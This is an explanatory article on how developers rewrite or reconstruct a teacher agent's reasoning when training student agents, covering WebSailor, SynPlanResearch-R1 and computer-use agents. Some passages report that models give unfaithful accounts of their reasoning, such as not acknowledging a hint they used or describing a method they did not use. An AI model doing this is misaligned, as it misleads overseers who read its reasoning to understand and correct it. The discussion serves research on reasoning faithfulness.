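# Rewriting or reconstructing a teacher model's reasoning when training agents on its trajectories

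## What a reconstructed thought is, and three ways it can be right or wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running a command, and reading the results. Most agents also write a little reasoning before each action. Developers often record a strong agent (the teacher) and train a smaller or cheaper model (the student) to imitate the record, called a trajectory. The record often lacks the teacher's reasoning or contains reasoning that the developers would rather not copy. In those cases, they give the logged actions to another model, the annotator, which writes a reason for each one. The student learns from these reconstructed thoughts.

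*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sets out the loop that trajectories commonly follow: a thought, then an action, then an observation, which is whatever the environment returns. In one example, an agent that can search Wikipedia is asked for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The agent searches for the orogeny, looks up "eastern sector" on the page, and reads that this sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a notice that the name refers to two distinct land regions, so the agent searches for "High Plains (United States)", reads that the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and gives that as its answer. The paper prints the example both with thoughts and as a bare list of actions and observations. In the version with thoughts, the first thought is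 a plan to find the orogeny, then the area, then the elevation.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student on such a record by adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the teacher's record. Developers usually don't train the student to predict the observations. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025), a method for training web-search agents, excludes observation tokens from the training loss. In the example, the student would learn to produce the search for "High Plains (United States)" and the thought before it, while Wikipedia's text would serve only as context. The student doesn't need to learn to write that text because Wikipedia will supply it.

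A student agent can do better when it trains on the teacher's thoughts as well as its actions. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student on a teacher's website tasks and tested it on WebArena, a benchmark of such tasks. The student succeeded on 41.5% of tasks when trained with the teacher's full thoughts and 33.6% when trained without them. Truncated thoughts were worse than none. Success fell to 31.0% when thoughts were cut off at 500 characters and 26.8% at 250, perhaps because the student learned to break off mid-sentence. This is only one benchmark, but it gives a reason to add complete thoughts to a log of bare actions.

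### Why the original thoughts go missing

Sometimes the provider hides the teacher's thoughts. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with the raw reasoning hidden and a summary optional. A student can copy only the visible text. *Structured Distillation* reports that when its teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, had a larger thinking budget, the visible thoughts did not get longer and the score of the student trained on them dropped to 24.4%. The paper attributes the drop to a weaker training signal in the visible text.

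Sometimes the thoughts are available but too long. A model's context window limits how much text it can attend to at once, and a web agent may make dozens of searches on one question. Li and colleagues found that when open models reason at length at every step, they quickly fill that window.

And sometimes there were never any thoughts to begin with, because a person did the task. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Factory*, point to recordings of people using websites and to the code changes that programmers submit: plenty of actions, no written reasoning. (The worked examples in *ReAct* came from people too, but there the annotators typed out their thoughts on top of their actions.)

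### What the annotator gets to see

Some notation. Take one step of a trajectory. Let *h* be the history, meaning the task and everything up to this point; *r* the thought; *a* the action; and *o* the next observation. At the step where the agent picks between the two High Plains, *h* is the question plus the first three actions and their results, ending with the notice about two regions. The action *a* is the search for "High Plains (United States)", and *o* is the passage with the elevations. (Pipelines differ on whether *h* includes earlier thoughts. Zhu and colleagues leave them out, so that they can fill in all the steps in parallel. Li and colleagues go step by step and feed the new thoughts back in.)

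Once deployed, the student has only *h* and must write *r* before choosing *a*. An annotator can work under the same restriction, writing a thought and an action from *h* alone. The developers keep the thought, which is called answer-blind, only if the action matches the logged one. Many attempts fail to match, especially when the action is a long command, so Zhu and colleagues show their annotator *h* and *a* and ask only for the thought, which makes the result answer-conditioned. Li and colleagues show theirs *o* as well.

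In principle, *o* should reveal almost nothing about *r*. A thought affects the outside world only through the action, so given the same history and action, Wikipedia returns the same page whatever the reason for the search. One exception is that a teacher that had memorised the page might have written a figure from it into its thought beforehand. An annotator may also need *o* to work out what an obscure action was for. Otherwise, if the annotator's text changes when it can see *o*, the change is hindsight. At the High Plains step, for example, the annotator might write that the American page will show a rise to 7,000 feet, a number that appears nowhere in *h*. A student trained on enough thoughts like that would practise stating results it can't yet know.

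Annotators are often told to hide that they knew the action or answer before writing the reasoning. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a method for household robots, instructs its annotator to put the reasoning before the action and not to write "I choose action XYZ because ...". *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to reason about questions with known answers, instructs its model to write a monologue that reads as a first encounter with the problem and never hints at the answer it has just seen. These instructions make sense because the student will have to reason before it acts or answers, but they mean that readers can't tell from the wording which came first.

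### Working backwards from an action

What would a perfect annotator do? It would treat the missing thought as an unknown and the logged action as evidence about it. Bayes' rule gives the recipe:

p(r | h, a) ∝ p(r | h) · p(a | h, r)

The left side, the posterior, is the probability that the teacher thought *r*, given the history and the action it then took. On the right, the prior p(r | h) is the probability of that thought given the history alone, and p(a | h, r) is the probability of the action given the history and that thought. Lin and colleagues apply the same rule to the reasoning between a question and its answer.

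Here is a made-up case at the High Plains step. Suppose the teacher would have had one of three thoughts:

- *Check*: find out what the two regions are before choosing.
- *Colorado*: the orogeny was in Colorado, so the American region must be the right one.
- *Recall*: the High Plains, from memory, lie east of the Rocky Mountains, so get the figure from the American page.

The teacher's priors are 0.6 for *Check*, 0.3 for *Colorado* and 0.1 for *Recall*. The probability of leading straight to the logged search is 0.1 for *Check*, 0.8 for *Colorado* and 0.5 for *Recall*, after which the agent might answer from memory instead. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.05. These sum to 0.35, the overall probability of the logged search, and dividing each product by that sum gives the posterior. An annotator that has memorised more geography than the teacher has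 priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but agrees about where each thought would lead.

| Thought | Chance it leads to the search | Teacher's prior | After seeing the search | Annotator's prior | After seeing the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Check* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| *Colorado* | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| *Recall* | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

The annotator narrowly favours *Recall*, a thought the teacher probably didn't have. It reasons correctly from the action but fills in the rest from its own prior. Answer-blind writing has the same problem. If the annotator draws thoughts from its own prior and developers keep the ones that lead to the logged action, the kept thoughts follow the same posterior of 0.04, 0.47 and 0.49.

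Even with the teacher's exact priors, the annotator would have only probabilities for each possible thought. If it always wrote the most likely one, *Colorado*, it would be wrong about the teacher in 31 cases out of 100. If it drew thoughts at random in proportion to the posterior, it would match the thought the teacher acted on in only about 52 cases out of 100 (0.17² + 0.69² + 0.14²). Over a large dataset, however, these random draws reproduce the same mix of thoughts and actions that the teacher would have produced at such steps, so a student might learn just as much from them as from the originals. But someone reading a single thought to find out why the teacher took a particular action would be misled about half the time. Both methods do worse with the geography-minded annotator. Its random draws match the teacher in about 40 cases out of 100, and always writing the thought it rates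 most probable matches in 14.

Real annotators are further from the ideal than this. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treats the reasoning between question and answer as an unknown in the same way, and notes that nobody can sample from the posterior directly, so its method keeps one rationale per question and revises it over many rounds. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model specifically to do the sampling. An annotator that is only prompted to justify an action does neither, and nothing ties its output to p(r | h) for the teacher or anyone else.

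Developers can fairly easily check the other factor. *Recon* (2026), a method for modelling how particular people write and respond, has an annotator produce several rationales for an observed action. It then hides the action, has another model predict it from the context and each rationale, and keeps the rationale whose prediction comes closest. This roughly measures p(a | h, r). On the High Plains step, it would tend to pick *Colorado*, whatever the teacher's priors were.

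There is good reason to want thoughts that score well on that measure. Lin and colleagues prove that showing a model the answer raises the average chance that its reasoning leads to that answer, and in the table above the average rises from 0.35 to 0.64. But a thought that leads to the action may not be the one the teacher had when it chose that action. It may not help the student either, since training on reasoning written with the answer in view can backfire.

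### Three tests

Someone who calls a reconstructed thought "good" could mean any of these:

- *The history supports it.* Everything in the thought follows from *h* or from common knowledge, with no errors and no hindsight, and it gives a sensible ground for *a*.
- *It is true to the teacher.* It states what actually led the teacher to the action.
- *The student's own thought is faithful.* This concerns a different piece of text, the one the student writes later on a task of its own. Does it state what actually leads the student to its action?

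The word "faithful" comes from research on explaining AI models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from "plausible". An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Their example, which resembles reconstructing a teacher's reasoning, is a separate component trained on written explanations to produce text about why another model decided as it did. They expect its explanations to be plausible but see no guarantee that they are faithful. They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

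According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a faithful chain of thought identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the output. It needn't report every internal computation. They also list sound logic among their criteria, but they concede that an accurate report of a model's bad reasoning is still faithful, which keeps faithfulness separate from correctness.

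Unfaithful reasoning is often post-hoc rationalization, which is written to support a conclusion already reached. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as carrying the prompt's influence to the answer, whereas in a rationalization the prompt determines the answer directly and the written reasoning doesn't affect it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Observation to Intervention* that filtering for correct answers can't separate the two, because both can end in the same correct answer.

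By this definition, every answer-conditioned thought is a post-hoc rationalization by the annotator, since the action was fixed before the annotator started writing. The thought may still match the teacher's reasoning, through luck or good inference. A student trained on such thoughts writes its own thought before acting, so the thought could come to determine the student's action. The student could also learn to choose the action some other way and write a thought that has no effect on the choice.

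A thought can pass one of these tests and fail another. The clearest case of support without truth is *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to train research agents to open web pages more often instead of only searching repeatedly. For each question, the researchers generated a random plan that started with a search, with each later action equally likely to be a search or a page visit. They put the plan in the teacher's prompt and began each of its thoughts with a matching cue, such as a sentence suggesting that it inspect one of the promising links. The teacher still decided what to search for, but the random plan had largely determined which tool it used.

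Afterwards, because the cues sounded stilted, Zeng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite every thought. They call this paraphrasing, but the prompt they print gives Claude the question, the steps so far and the current action, not the thought it is replacing. The prompt also includes the instruction that the new thought "must logically justify the current Action". So Claude might write that one of the results looks likely to contain the figure and is worth opening, and the history may fully support that reason. The new thought won't mention the coin flip, because an annotator that gives a reason zero probability beforehand will still give it zero probability after seeing the evidence.

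The reverse also happens. Suppose the teacher at the High Plains step really had taken the notice to mean that one region was in the United States and the other in Canada, and searched for the American one for that reason. Nothing in the notice supports that reading. A reconstructed thought that repeated the error would be true to the teacher but fail on support. A developer who filtered the data for accuracy would discard it, and would be right to do so if the aim is a competent student.

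Faithfulness in the student varies independently of both. Suppose the teacher acted on *Recall* and the annotator wrote *Colorado*. After many examples like this, the student may learn to check where the question is set and choose the page accordingly. Its own *Colorado* thoughts are then faithful, even though it learned them from text that was false about the teacher. If the teacher did reason from Colorado and the annotator got it right, the student might still learn a simpler rule, such as choosing whichever page has "United States" in the title, and write the sentence about Colorado anyway. The history supports that thought and it matches the teacher's reasoning, but it doesn't determine the student's choice. Telling these two students apart takes an experiment, such as swapping the thought and seeing whether the action changes. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent built on the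 model Qwen3-8B never moved a locked file when it acted on its own reasoning, but did so in 43 of 114 cases when given reasoning written for an unlocked one.

The teacher's original thought, even when it is available, doesn't settle what is true to the teacher, because the original may be unfaithful too. Barez and colleagues collect evidence of this. In one experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt, and the models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. (Barez and colleagues note, citing a critique, that hint tests can overstate the problem.) In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised lookup table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. A reconstruction that matched the teacher's original thought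 word for word would therefore omit whatever the original left out. An annotator could also name a reason that the teacher acted on but never wrote down, though this would be hard to verify.

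## WebSailor: discarding a search agent's long thoughts and writing short ones

WebSailor is a family of web-search agents that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released in July 2025. Its teachers were open reasoning models, which write long chains of thought that anyone running them can read. Li and colleagues kept the teachers' actions, deleted the thoughts, and had a different model write a short reason for each action.

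### From a hard question to a training example

The pipeline begins with questions that offer no obvious place to start searching. Li and colleagues picked a rare entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts, searched the web for things connected with it, and kept going until they had a dense graph of entities and relations. They based each question on a small part of such a graph and blurred the details, for example by replacing an exact date with "in the early 2010s" or a founder's name with an initial. One question asks for a tree-ring chronology whose last year is also the year in which the writer of an early Christian hymn died. Li and colleagues judge that human researchers couldn't solve these questions in two hours.

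Next, a reasoning model such as QwQ-32B attempts the questions in the ReAct loop. It has one tool that runs Google searches and another that opens pages and returns a summary of each. DeepSeek-R1, another open reasoning model, answered only 38.9% of the questions correctly, partly because blurring the details can leave a question with more than one valid answer.

Then the thoughts come out. What remains of a successful attempt is a bare sequence of actions and observations, which Li and colleagues describe as the "what" and "how" of the solution without the "why". An annotator puts the "why" back, one step at a time. They don't name this model, and describe it only as a powerful instruction-following one. In the notation introduced earlier, their equation for it is:

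r̂ₜ ~ π*(r | ĥₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here *t* is the step number, π* is the annotator, and ~ means that the new thought r̂ₜ is sampled from the annotator's output. The annotator's input is the action aₜ, the resulting observation oₜ, and ĥₜ, the history with the teacher's earlier thoughts replaced by the annotator's own. Li and colleagues also require the annotator to write briefly.

The teacher's original thought doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the annotator has to infer a motive for each step instead of summarising or paraphrasing the teacher's. A summary of the original thought would also have been short, and it would have stayed tied to what the teacher wrote, but Li and colleagues don't discuss that option. The history the annotator reads also contains the thoughts it has already rebuilt. If it supplies a wrong motive at step 3, it reads that motive as part of the record at step 4 and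 has to write something consistent with it. The resulting reasoning should be coherent, but it may drift away from the teacher's.

The student trains only on trajectories that pass three filters. The final answer must be correct, the whole trajectory must fit in 32,000 tokens, and it must contain more than five tool calls, because Li and colleagues expect planning to appear mainly in longer runs. They don't say whether they counted the tokens before or after swapping in the short thoughts. If they counted before, the swap didn't help any trajectory meet the length limit. None of the filters checks the thoughts, so a trajectory isn't rejected for containing invented reasons.

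The fine-tuning uses just over 2,000 examples, and the students are ordinary (non-reasoning) Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Li and colleagues call this stage a "cold start" because it makes the student good enough to begin reinforcement learning. In that next stage, the student attempts each question eight times. Training raises the probability of what it wrote in attempts that scored above the average for that question and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the others. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the student can't learn from the comparison, so the question is replaced in the batch by a copy of one with mixed results.

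A correct answer earns 90% of the reward, and putting thoughts and tool calls inside the right tags earns the other 10%. If the answer is correct, the content of the thoughts doesn't affect the reward. The student's thoughts therefore start as imitations of the annotator's and then change in whatever way helps, or at least doesn't hurt, its answers.

### How the next observation gets into a thought

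The oₜ in the equation introduces hindsight. The crudest result is a leaked fact, such as the 7,000 feet in the High Plains example. A developer could catch many of these leaks by checking each fact in a thought against the history.

Hindsight can also affect how confident a thought sounds, which would be harder to catch. Suppose the teacher opens ten promising pages after ten very similar histories, and seven of the pages contain the answer. The annotator, which has seen all ten, writes "this page should settle the question" before the seven and "this page may be worth a look" before the other three. No fact has leaked, but in the training data the confident wording always comes before a page that contains the answer.

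The student can't reproduce that link, because it has to write the thought before it sees the page. It has learned two wordings for the same kind of history, so it will use the confident one about seven times in ten, roughly at random. Whichever wording it uses, the page has a 70% chance of containing the answer. A reader of the student's thoughts would naturally but wrongly take the confident wording as a sign that the student had better grounds on that occasion.

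Li and colleagues don't report how often hindsight of either sort occurred or explain why the annotator needs to see oₜ. Seeing it can help with obscure actions, but WebSailor's actions are seldom obscure. A search query is a phrase in plain words, and every page visit includes a short written goal, such as finding the make and model of a computer. The teacher wrote those goals, so some of its reasoning remains after the deletion, and an annotator could build on that without seeing the page.

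### What the short thoughts look like

Li and colleagues print a ten-step trajectory in which the agent has to identify the first computer that a software developer bought jointly with their father in the 1980s. The clues are that the developer claimed to have made a solar-powered fridge, lived "in a hole in the map", enjoyed caving and remembered a developers' conference in Edinburgh.

The thought at step 3 is that "hole in the map" is a highly distinctive phrase, and the agent searches for it together with the fridge. The thought at step 4 is that an article on the news site LWN.net quotes the phrase, and the agent opens the article, which leads it to the programmer Joey Hess. Further searches confirm the fridge, and at step 9 the agent opens a blog entry with "atari" in its address. It answers that the computer was an Atari 130XE.

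In nearly all the thoughts, the agent states what it has established, what is still missing, and how the next action should supply it. It never raises a candidate and rejects it, or changes its mind halfway through a thought. It also drops unresolved questions without comment. At step 8, it searches for evidence that Hess likes caving. The two results the paper prints from that search are about people with similar names, and in the next thought the agent moves on to the computer without mentioning caving.

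Li and colleagues don't say which model wrote the trajectory, but it was very probably the trained student. The question comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on which they tested their agents, while their training questions came from their own graphs. If so, the example shows what the student learned to write. The last thought opens with the words "To arrive at the answer" and the name of the computer, and then recounts how the searches led there.

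A single example can't show where the student got this way of opening. A student could easily pick it up from its training data, because an annotator that writes the thought before a final answer always has the answer in front of it. But many models sum up their work like this without any such training, and by step 10 the student had legitimately learned the answer from the blog entry.

### The two reasons for not training on the originals

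Li and colleagues discard the long thoughts for two reasons. They worry that a student trained to copy a reasoning model's strong, wordy style would be less able to develop its own ways of exploring, a problem they call stylistic contamination. The other reason is context overload, the crowding of the context window described earlier.

Long thoughts can overload an agent's context. For example, if a teacher writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each of 20 tool calls, its thoughts take up 30,000 tokens, which leaves almost no room for search results within a 32,000-token limit. At 100 tokens per thought, they would take up 2,000 tokens.

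The argument about style is weaker, because the annotator has a style too. Every thought in the "hole in the map" trajectory reads like a paragraph from a progress report. If copying one model's style stifles exploration, it isn't clear why copying another's would be harmless, and WebSailor reports no experiment that tests this. Short thoughts might constrain the student less, but they might just as well remove the exploration, including dead ends, that long thoughts would show it.

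*WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier agent from an Alibaba group that overlaps with WebSailor's, uses two sets of trajectories. GPT-4o produced one with short thoughts, averaging 510 tokens, and the reasoning model QwQ-Plus produced the other with long thoughts, averaging 1,599 tokens. These are the models' original thoughts, written before they acted. Each student trained on only one set because mixing the two brought no significant improvement.

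Wu and colleagues then compared training on short thoughts with training on long ones, using 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. They counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was correct. QwQ-32B, the only student that was already a reasoning model, solved 44.7% after training on short thoughts and 58.3% after training on long ones. The two ordinary Qwen models gained much less from the long thoughts, with one going from 34.0% to 35.9% and the other from 42.7% to 45.6%.

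However, the long thoughts made far more runs invalid, often because the student repeated itself until it ran out of context. The share of invalid runs rose from 0.7% to 21.4% for one of the ordinary models, from 4.2% to 13.6% for the other, and from 1.0% to 13.3% for QwQ-32B.

This supports the worry about context overload but not the one about style, since all three students solved at least slightly more questions after copying the wordy teacher. It also makes WebSailor's choice look reasonable for its own students, which were ordinary Qwen models with little to gain from long thoughts. But the two teachers differed in much more than the length of their thoughts, and the trajectories with short thoughts contained about twice as many actions on average (4.56 against 2.31), so any of these differences could have affected the students' scores.

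### What the scores leave untested

Li and colleagues had two versions of every WebSailor trajectory, with the same actions and observations but different thoughts. They could have isolated the effect of replacing the thoughts by training one student on each version. They report no such comparison, so it's impossible to tell from their benchmark scores whether the replacement helped.

WebSailor's scores were good for July 2025. Its largest model answered 12.0% of the questions on the English version of BrowseComp and 30.1% on the Chinese version. The best WebDancer agent scored 3.8% and 18.0%, and OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product, scored 51.5% and 42.9%. On the English questions, WebSailor scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1, a potential teacher, which got 9.5% with browsing tools in the same kind of loop.

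These numbers don't isolate the effect of the short thoughts, because WebSailor's training questions and reinforcement learning also differed from WebDancer's. More than half of WebDancer's training trajectories needed only two tool calls, whereas all of WebSailor's had at least six. Li and colleagues credit the synthetic questions and the reinforcement learning for their 7-billion-parameter agent's lead over older agents several times its size. They test the fine-tuning stage as a whole by training a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone. That model finished well behind the one that was fine-tuned first, and the gap was widest on the English BrowseComp questions. Fine-tuning on examples therefore helped, but the test doesn't show which thoughts the examples should contain.

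SynPlanResearch-R1, which used random plans to make a search agent open more pages, includes a comparison closer to the missing one. Zeng and colleagues ran their pipeline with and without the step in which Claude rewrites every thought. Without that step, the student trained on the teacher's original thoughts, including their stilted cues.

| Benchmark | Claude's thoughts | Teacher's original thoughts |
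|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (four benchmarks) | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding facts within websites) | 0.474 | 0.461 |
| GAIA (four attempts) | 0.510 | 0.507 |

The rewritten thoughts scored higher every time, but by margins small enough to be noise. Removing the cues from the teacher's thoughts, which changed its actions, had a much larger effect. Scores fell to 0.609 on multi-step questions and 0.411 on WebWalkerQA, but rose to 0.511 on GPQA. Zeng and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether the reasoning leads to the right tool use, and that concise wording matters little.

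That conclusion may not apply to WebSailor. The agent in that study could make at most eight tool calls, so long thoughts had less chance to accumulate. Both versions of the student were also trained with reinforcement learning afterwards, which could have evened out an early difference.

### A known cause that the new thoughts leave out

SynPlanResearch-R1 also differs from WebSailor in that its annotator, Claude, sees the current action but not its result. Zeng and colleagues say that the new thought should be consistent with the result, even though Claude can't see it. Hiding the result keeps Claude from using hindsight about what a page contains, but it doesn't ensure that the thought gives the teacher's real reason for opening the page.

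Unusually, outsiders know a large part of that reason, because coin flips had filled in the three- to eight-step plans. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, followed the plan in just 28% of trajectories when it appeared only in the prompt, and in 77% when the cues were added.

The teacher opened an average of 0.05 pages per question on its own and 1.64 with the plan and the cues. Going by those averages, about 97% of the page visits happened only because of the plan and its cues. When the teacher opened a page, it was nearly always because a random number generator had selected a page visit for that step, and the teacher then picked which page.

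Claude's rewritten thoughts almost certainly don't mention the plan, though this is an inference from the set-up because Zeng and colleagues don't print any of them. The plan isn't on the list of things Claude receives. The list includes a "user prompt", and the teacher's prompt contained the plan, but the description of the algorithm uses the same symbol for the question alone. Claude also has to justify each action, and citing the plan would be a strange way to do that. Zeng and colleagues want the rewriting to preserve each cue's "directive intent", so the new thought still has to lead towards a page visit, but for a reason found in the search results.

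The teacher's original thoughts might have explained its actions more accurately than the rewritten ones. The teacher could read the plan and was instructed to follow it, so it may sometimes have written that the plan called for a page visit next. If so, the rewriting removed the only accurate record of why the teacher visited the page.

A developer who wants a good search agent may not mind. The student never sees a plan. In one printed example, the student is working on a puzzle about a Rubik's Cube. After two searches, it decides to open the Wikipedia article because the article should describe the cube's structure in full. The article lists which colours sit on opposite faces, which is what the student needed. Its reason was sensible and may well have been what led it to that article at that moment. The coin flips explain why it is so ready to open pages in general, but no thought in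 its training data would have taught it to mention them.

### Rewriting the actions as well

WebSailor and SynPlanResearch-R1 both keep the teacher's actions unchanged. Another way to get shorter training examples is to have the teacher redo the whole task more briefly. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* as a baseline for their own method, which is meant to keep small students from getting stuck repeating nearly the same failed search.

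For every successful trajectory with at least four steps, they showed the teacher, GPT-4.1, its earlier solution and asked it to solve the question again in fewer steps. The average length fell from 4.98 steps to 2.65. In one sense these thoughts are more genuine than WebSailor's, because the same model wrote each thought and then chose the next action. But the teacher already knew how the search would end, so hindsight could shape the actions as well as the thoughts.

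In the High Plains example, a teacher on its second attempt could skip the orogeny and immediately search for the elevation of the High Plains in the United States. That saves several steps, but the question doesn't mention the High Plains. A student that copied the move would be practising searches for things it had no way of knowing about. Cao and colleagues prompted the teacher to make at least one search and not go straight to the answer, which suggests they foresaw a version of this problem.

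Cutting the teacher's redundant steps made almost no difference to the students' scores. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from more than one page, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 66.4% with the shorter trajectories and 66.6% with the originals. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 62.0% with the shorter ones and 61.6% with the originals. The paper's own method, which penalises the student for getting stuck in loops, reached 70.8% with Qwen3 and 67.0% with Llama. HotpotQA questions take less work than WebSailor's, though, so context overload was probably never much of a problem.

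### Whether WebSailor's successor kept the practice

In *WebSailor-V2*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a successor web-search agent on a wider range of synthetic questions. They briefly describe how strong open models solved the questions to produce the fine-tuning data, and how rejection sampling (generating many attempts and keeping the good ones) maintained its quality. They don't mention deleting or rebuilding thoughts in that description.

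Both of the original reasons for replacing long thoughts with short ones had weakened by then. The new student starts from a reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, so it already writes long thoughts, and WebDancer's results suggest that such a student gains the most from training on them. Its context length is 128,000 tokens, four times the old limit on trajectories, which leaves much more room for long thoughts.

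WebSailor-V2 did far better than the original, with fewer than half the parameters of the largest WebSailor. It scored 24.4% on the English BrowseComp questions after fine-tuning alone and 35.3% after reinforcement learning. Even when limited to a 32,000-token context, it scored around 16%, against the older agent's 12.0%. But it also had a newer base model, harder questions and two extra tools, so like the first WebSailor's scores, the improvement doesn't show how the thoughts affected performance.

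A published trajectory from the new agent reads quite differently from the "hole in the map" one. The agent is looking for a company whose founder changed roles in 2007 or 2008, and its first thought is several hundred words long. It restates the clues, guesses at the industry, proposes companies and drops them ("Perhaps 'Covance'? Not sure."), and only then decides to search. The first WebSailor's developers deleted thoughts of roughly this kind from the teachers' trajectories. But a student built on a reasoning model might well write like this whatever its fine-tuning examples looked like, so the trajectory doesn't show whether those examples contained the teachers' original thoughts.

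## Computer-use agents: supplying thoughts for recordings of people at work

WebSailor deleted thoughts that its teachers had written, but the training data for computer-use agents often contains no thoughts. These agents look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard, and many learn from recordings of people. A recording of someone editing a spreadsheet holds only pictures of the screen and a log of clicks and keystrokes.

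### Thoughts for 312 recordings

He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, built an agent called PC Agent-E from 312 such recordings. Two people made the recordings on Windows computers in a single day, spending roughly three minutes on each.

For every action, Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives the task, up to 50 earlier actions with the thoughts it has already reconstructed for them, the current action, the name of any element the person clicked, and the screenshot from the moment of the decision. A red mark on the screenshot shows where the click landed. Claude must recreate the thinking behind the action as if it had taken the action itself, including what it sees, whether the previous action worked, and how far along the task is. It must not use hindsight or mention the red marks, which weren't on the screen at the time.

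Unlike WebSailor's annotator, Claude doesn't see the result of the action it is explaining. But it does know where the click landed, and that can influence even the part of the thought that seems only to describe the screen. A Windows desktop may show a hundred buttons and menu items, and Claude can describe just the few near the red mark. The student doesn't get the mark, so it has to work out which button matters before it can write a similar description. It may therefore have largely chosen its action before it writes any reason for it.

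He and colleagues then gave Claude the same screenshots without the person's action and collected nine alternative actions for each step, with Claude writing a thought before choosing each one. Nine-tenths of the thoughts that the final agent learned to write were therefore Claude's original thoughts, although reconstructed thoughts still made up the history in each training example.

The student was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that reads images and text. On WindowsAgentArena-V2, a benchmark of 141 Windows tasks, it scored 14.9% before training, 17.2% after training on the human recordings with reconstructed thoughts, and 36.0% once the alternatives were added. Claude scored 32.6%.

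None of these results measures the effect of the reconstructed thoughts alone. The rise from 14.9% to 17.2% is about three tasks, and it could come from the people's actions, Claude's explanations or both, because He and colleagues report no run on the recordings without thoughts. A student trained on 3,120 trajectories that Claude produced by itself scored 26.2%, and one trained with a tenth of those replaced by the human recordings scored 26.9%, a difference of one task. So the reconstructed thoughts did no visible harm, but the experiment is too small to show that they helped.

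### Longer thoughts that check the previous step

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) used a much larger set of 22,625 recordings from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. The recordings cost about $20,000, and generating the thoughts with Claude cost about 60 cents per task, or 3 cents per step.

As a first precaution, Wang and colleagues avoid screenshots that show the student where to click. The pointer is already over the button at the moment of a click, so they go back to before it started moving and take the last frame that looks different.

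Claude 3.7 Sonnet then has three roles. As "reflector", it compares the screenshots from before and after an action and checks whether the step was correct and necessary. As "generator", it writes the thought from the task, the earlier actions and reflections, the screenshots and the action itself. As "summarizer", it makes vague task descriptions precise and scores the whole recording.

The student doesn't train on steps that the reflector rejects. This is an advantage over explaining every action, because someone who misses a button by a few pixels had no reason to click there, and an annotator that had to justify the click would have to invent one. In OpenCUA, the student can still learn from the mistake, because it trains on the thought for a later step, which can point out the mistake and plan a correction.

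However, the filter also introduces some hindsight. The generator's thoughts include predictions of what the action will do, and the reflector removes steps that turned out badly, so nearly every prediction the student learns to write comes before an action that worked.

The stated goal can also come from hindsight. He and colleagues let their workers edit a task description afterwards to match what they had actually done. *Learning with Challenges* (2026), a method for training phone agents, goes further. Its annotator sees the screen before and after an action and writes a thought that a good agent "could have" had beforehand. Another prompt then asks for a natural-sounding user request based on the list of actions and thoughts. In data like this, the actions fit the goal because someone wrote the goal to fit the actions. (The words "could have" are at least candid, since they ask only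 for a plausible reason.)

### What OpenCUA's tests show

Wang and colleagues ran several comparisons on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications.

| Comparison | Version | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thought in training | Short | 11.5% |
| | Long and reflective | 15.3% |
| Training examples | All with thoughts | 13.1% |
| | Mixed, some with only a one-line action | 18.5% |
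| What the trained student writes before acting | One-line action | 16.9% |
| | Thought and action | 18.5% |
| | Screen description, thought and action | 17.6% |

The differences between versions of the same student are still informative, although these students are small and their scores are old. The largest OpenCUA agent reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark. By January 2026, *OS-Symphony* (2026) reported 74.1% on OSWorld when its agent had two attempts at each task, compared with 72.4% for humans.

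The table leaves out the largest difference. A student trained on about 27,000 recordings as bare pairs of screenshots and actions succeeded on 4.4% of tasks, while one trained with the full recipe on about the same number of recordings succeeded on 18.5%. Wang and colleagues present this as the case for adding thoughts. The result suggests that thoughts help, but the full recipe also changed how the student sees its history and which other data it trains on, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the thoughts.

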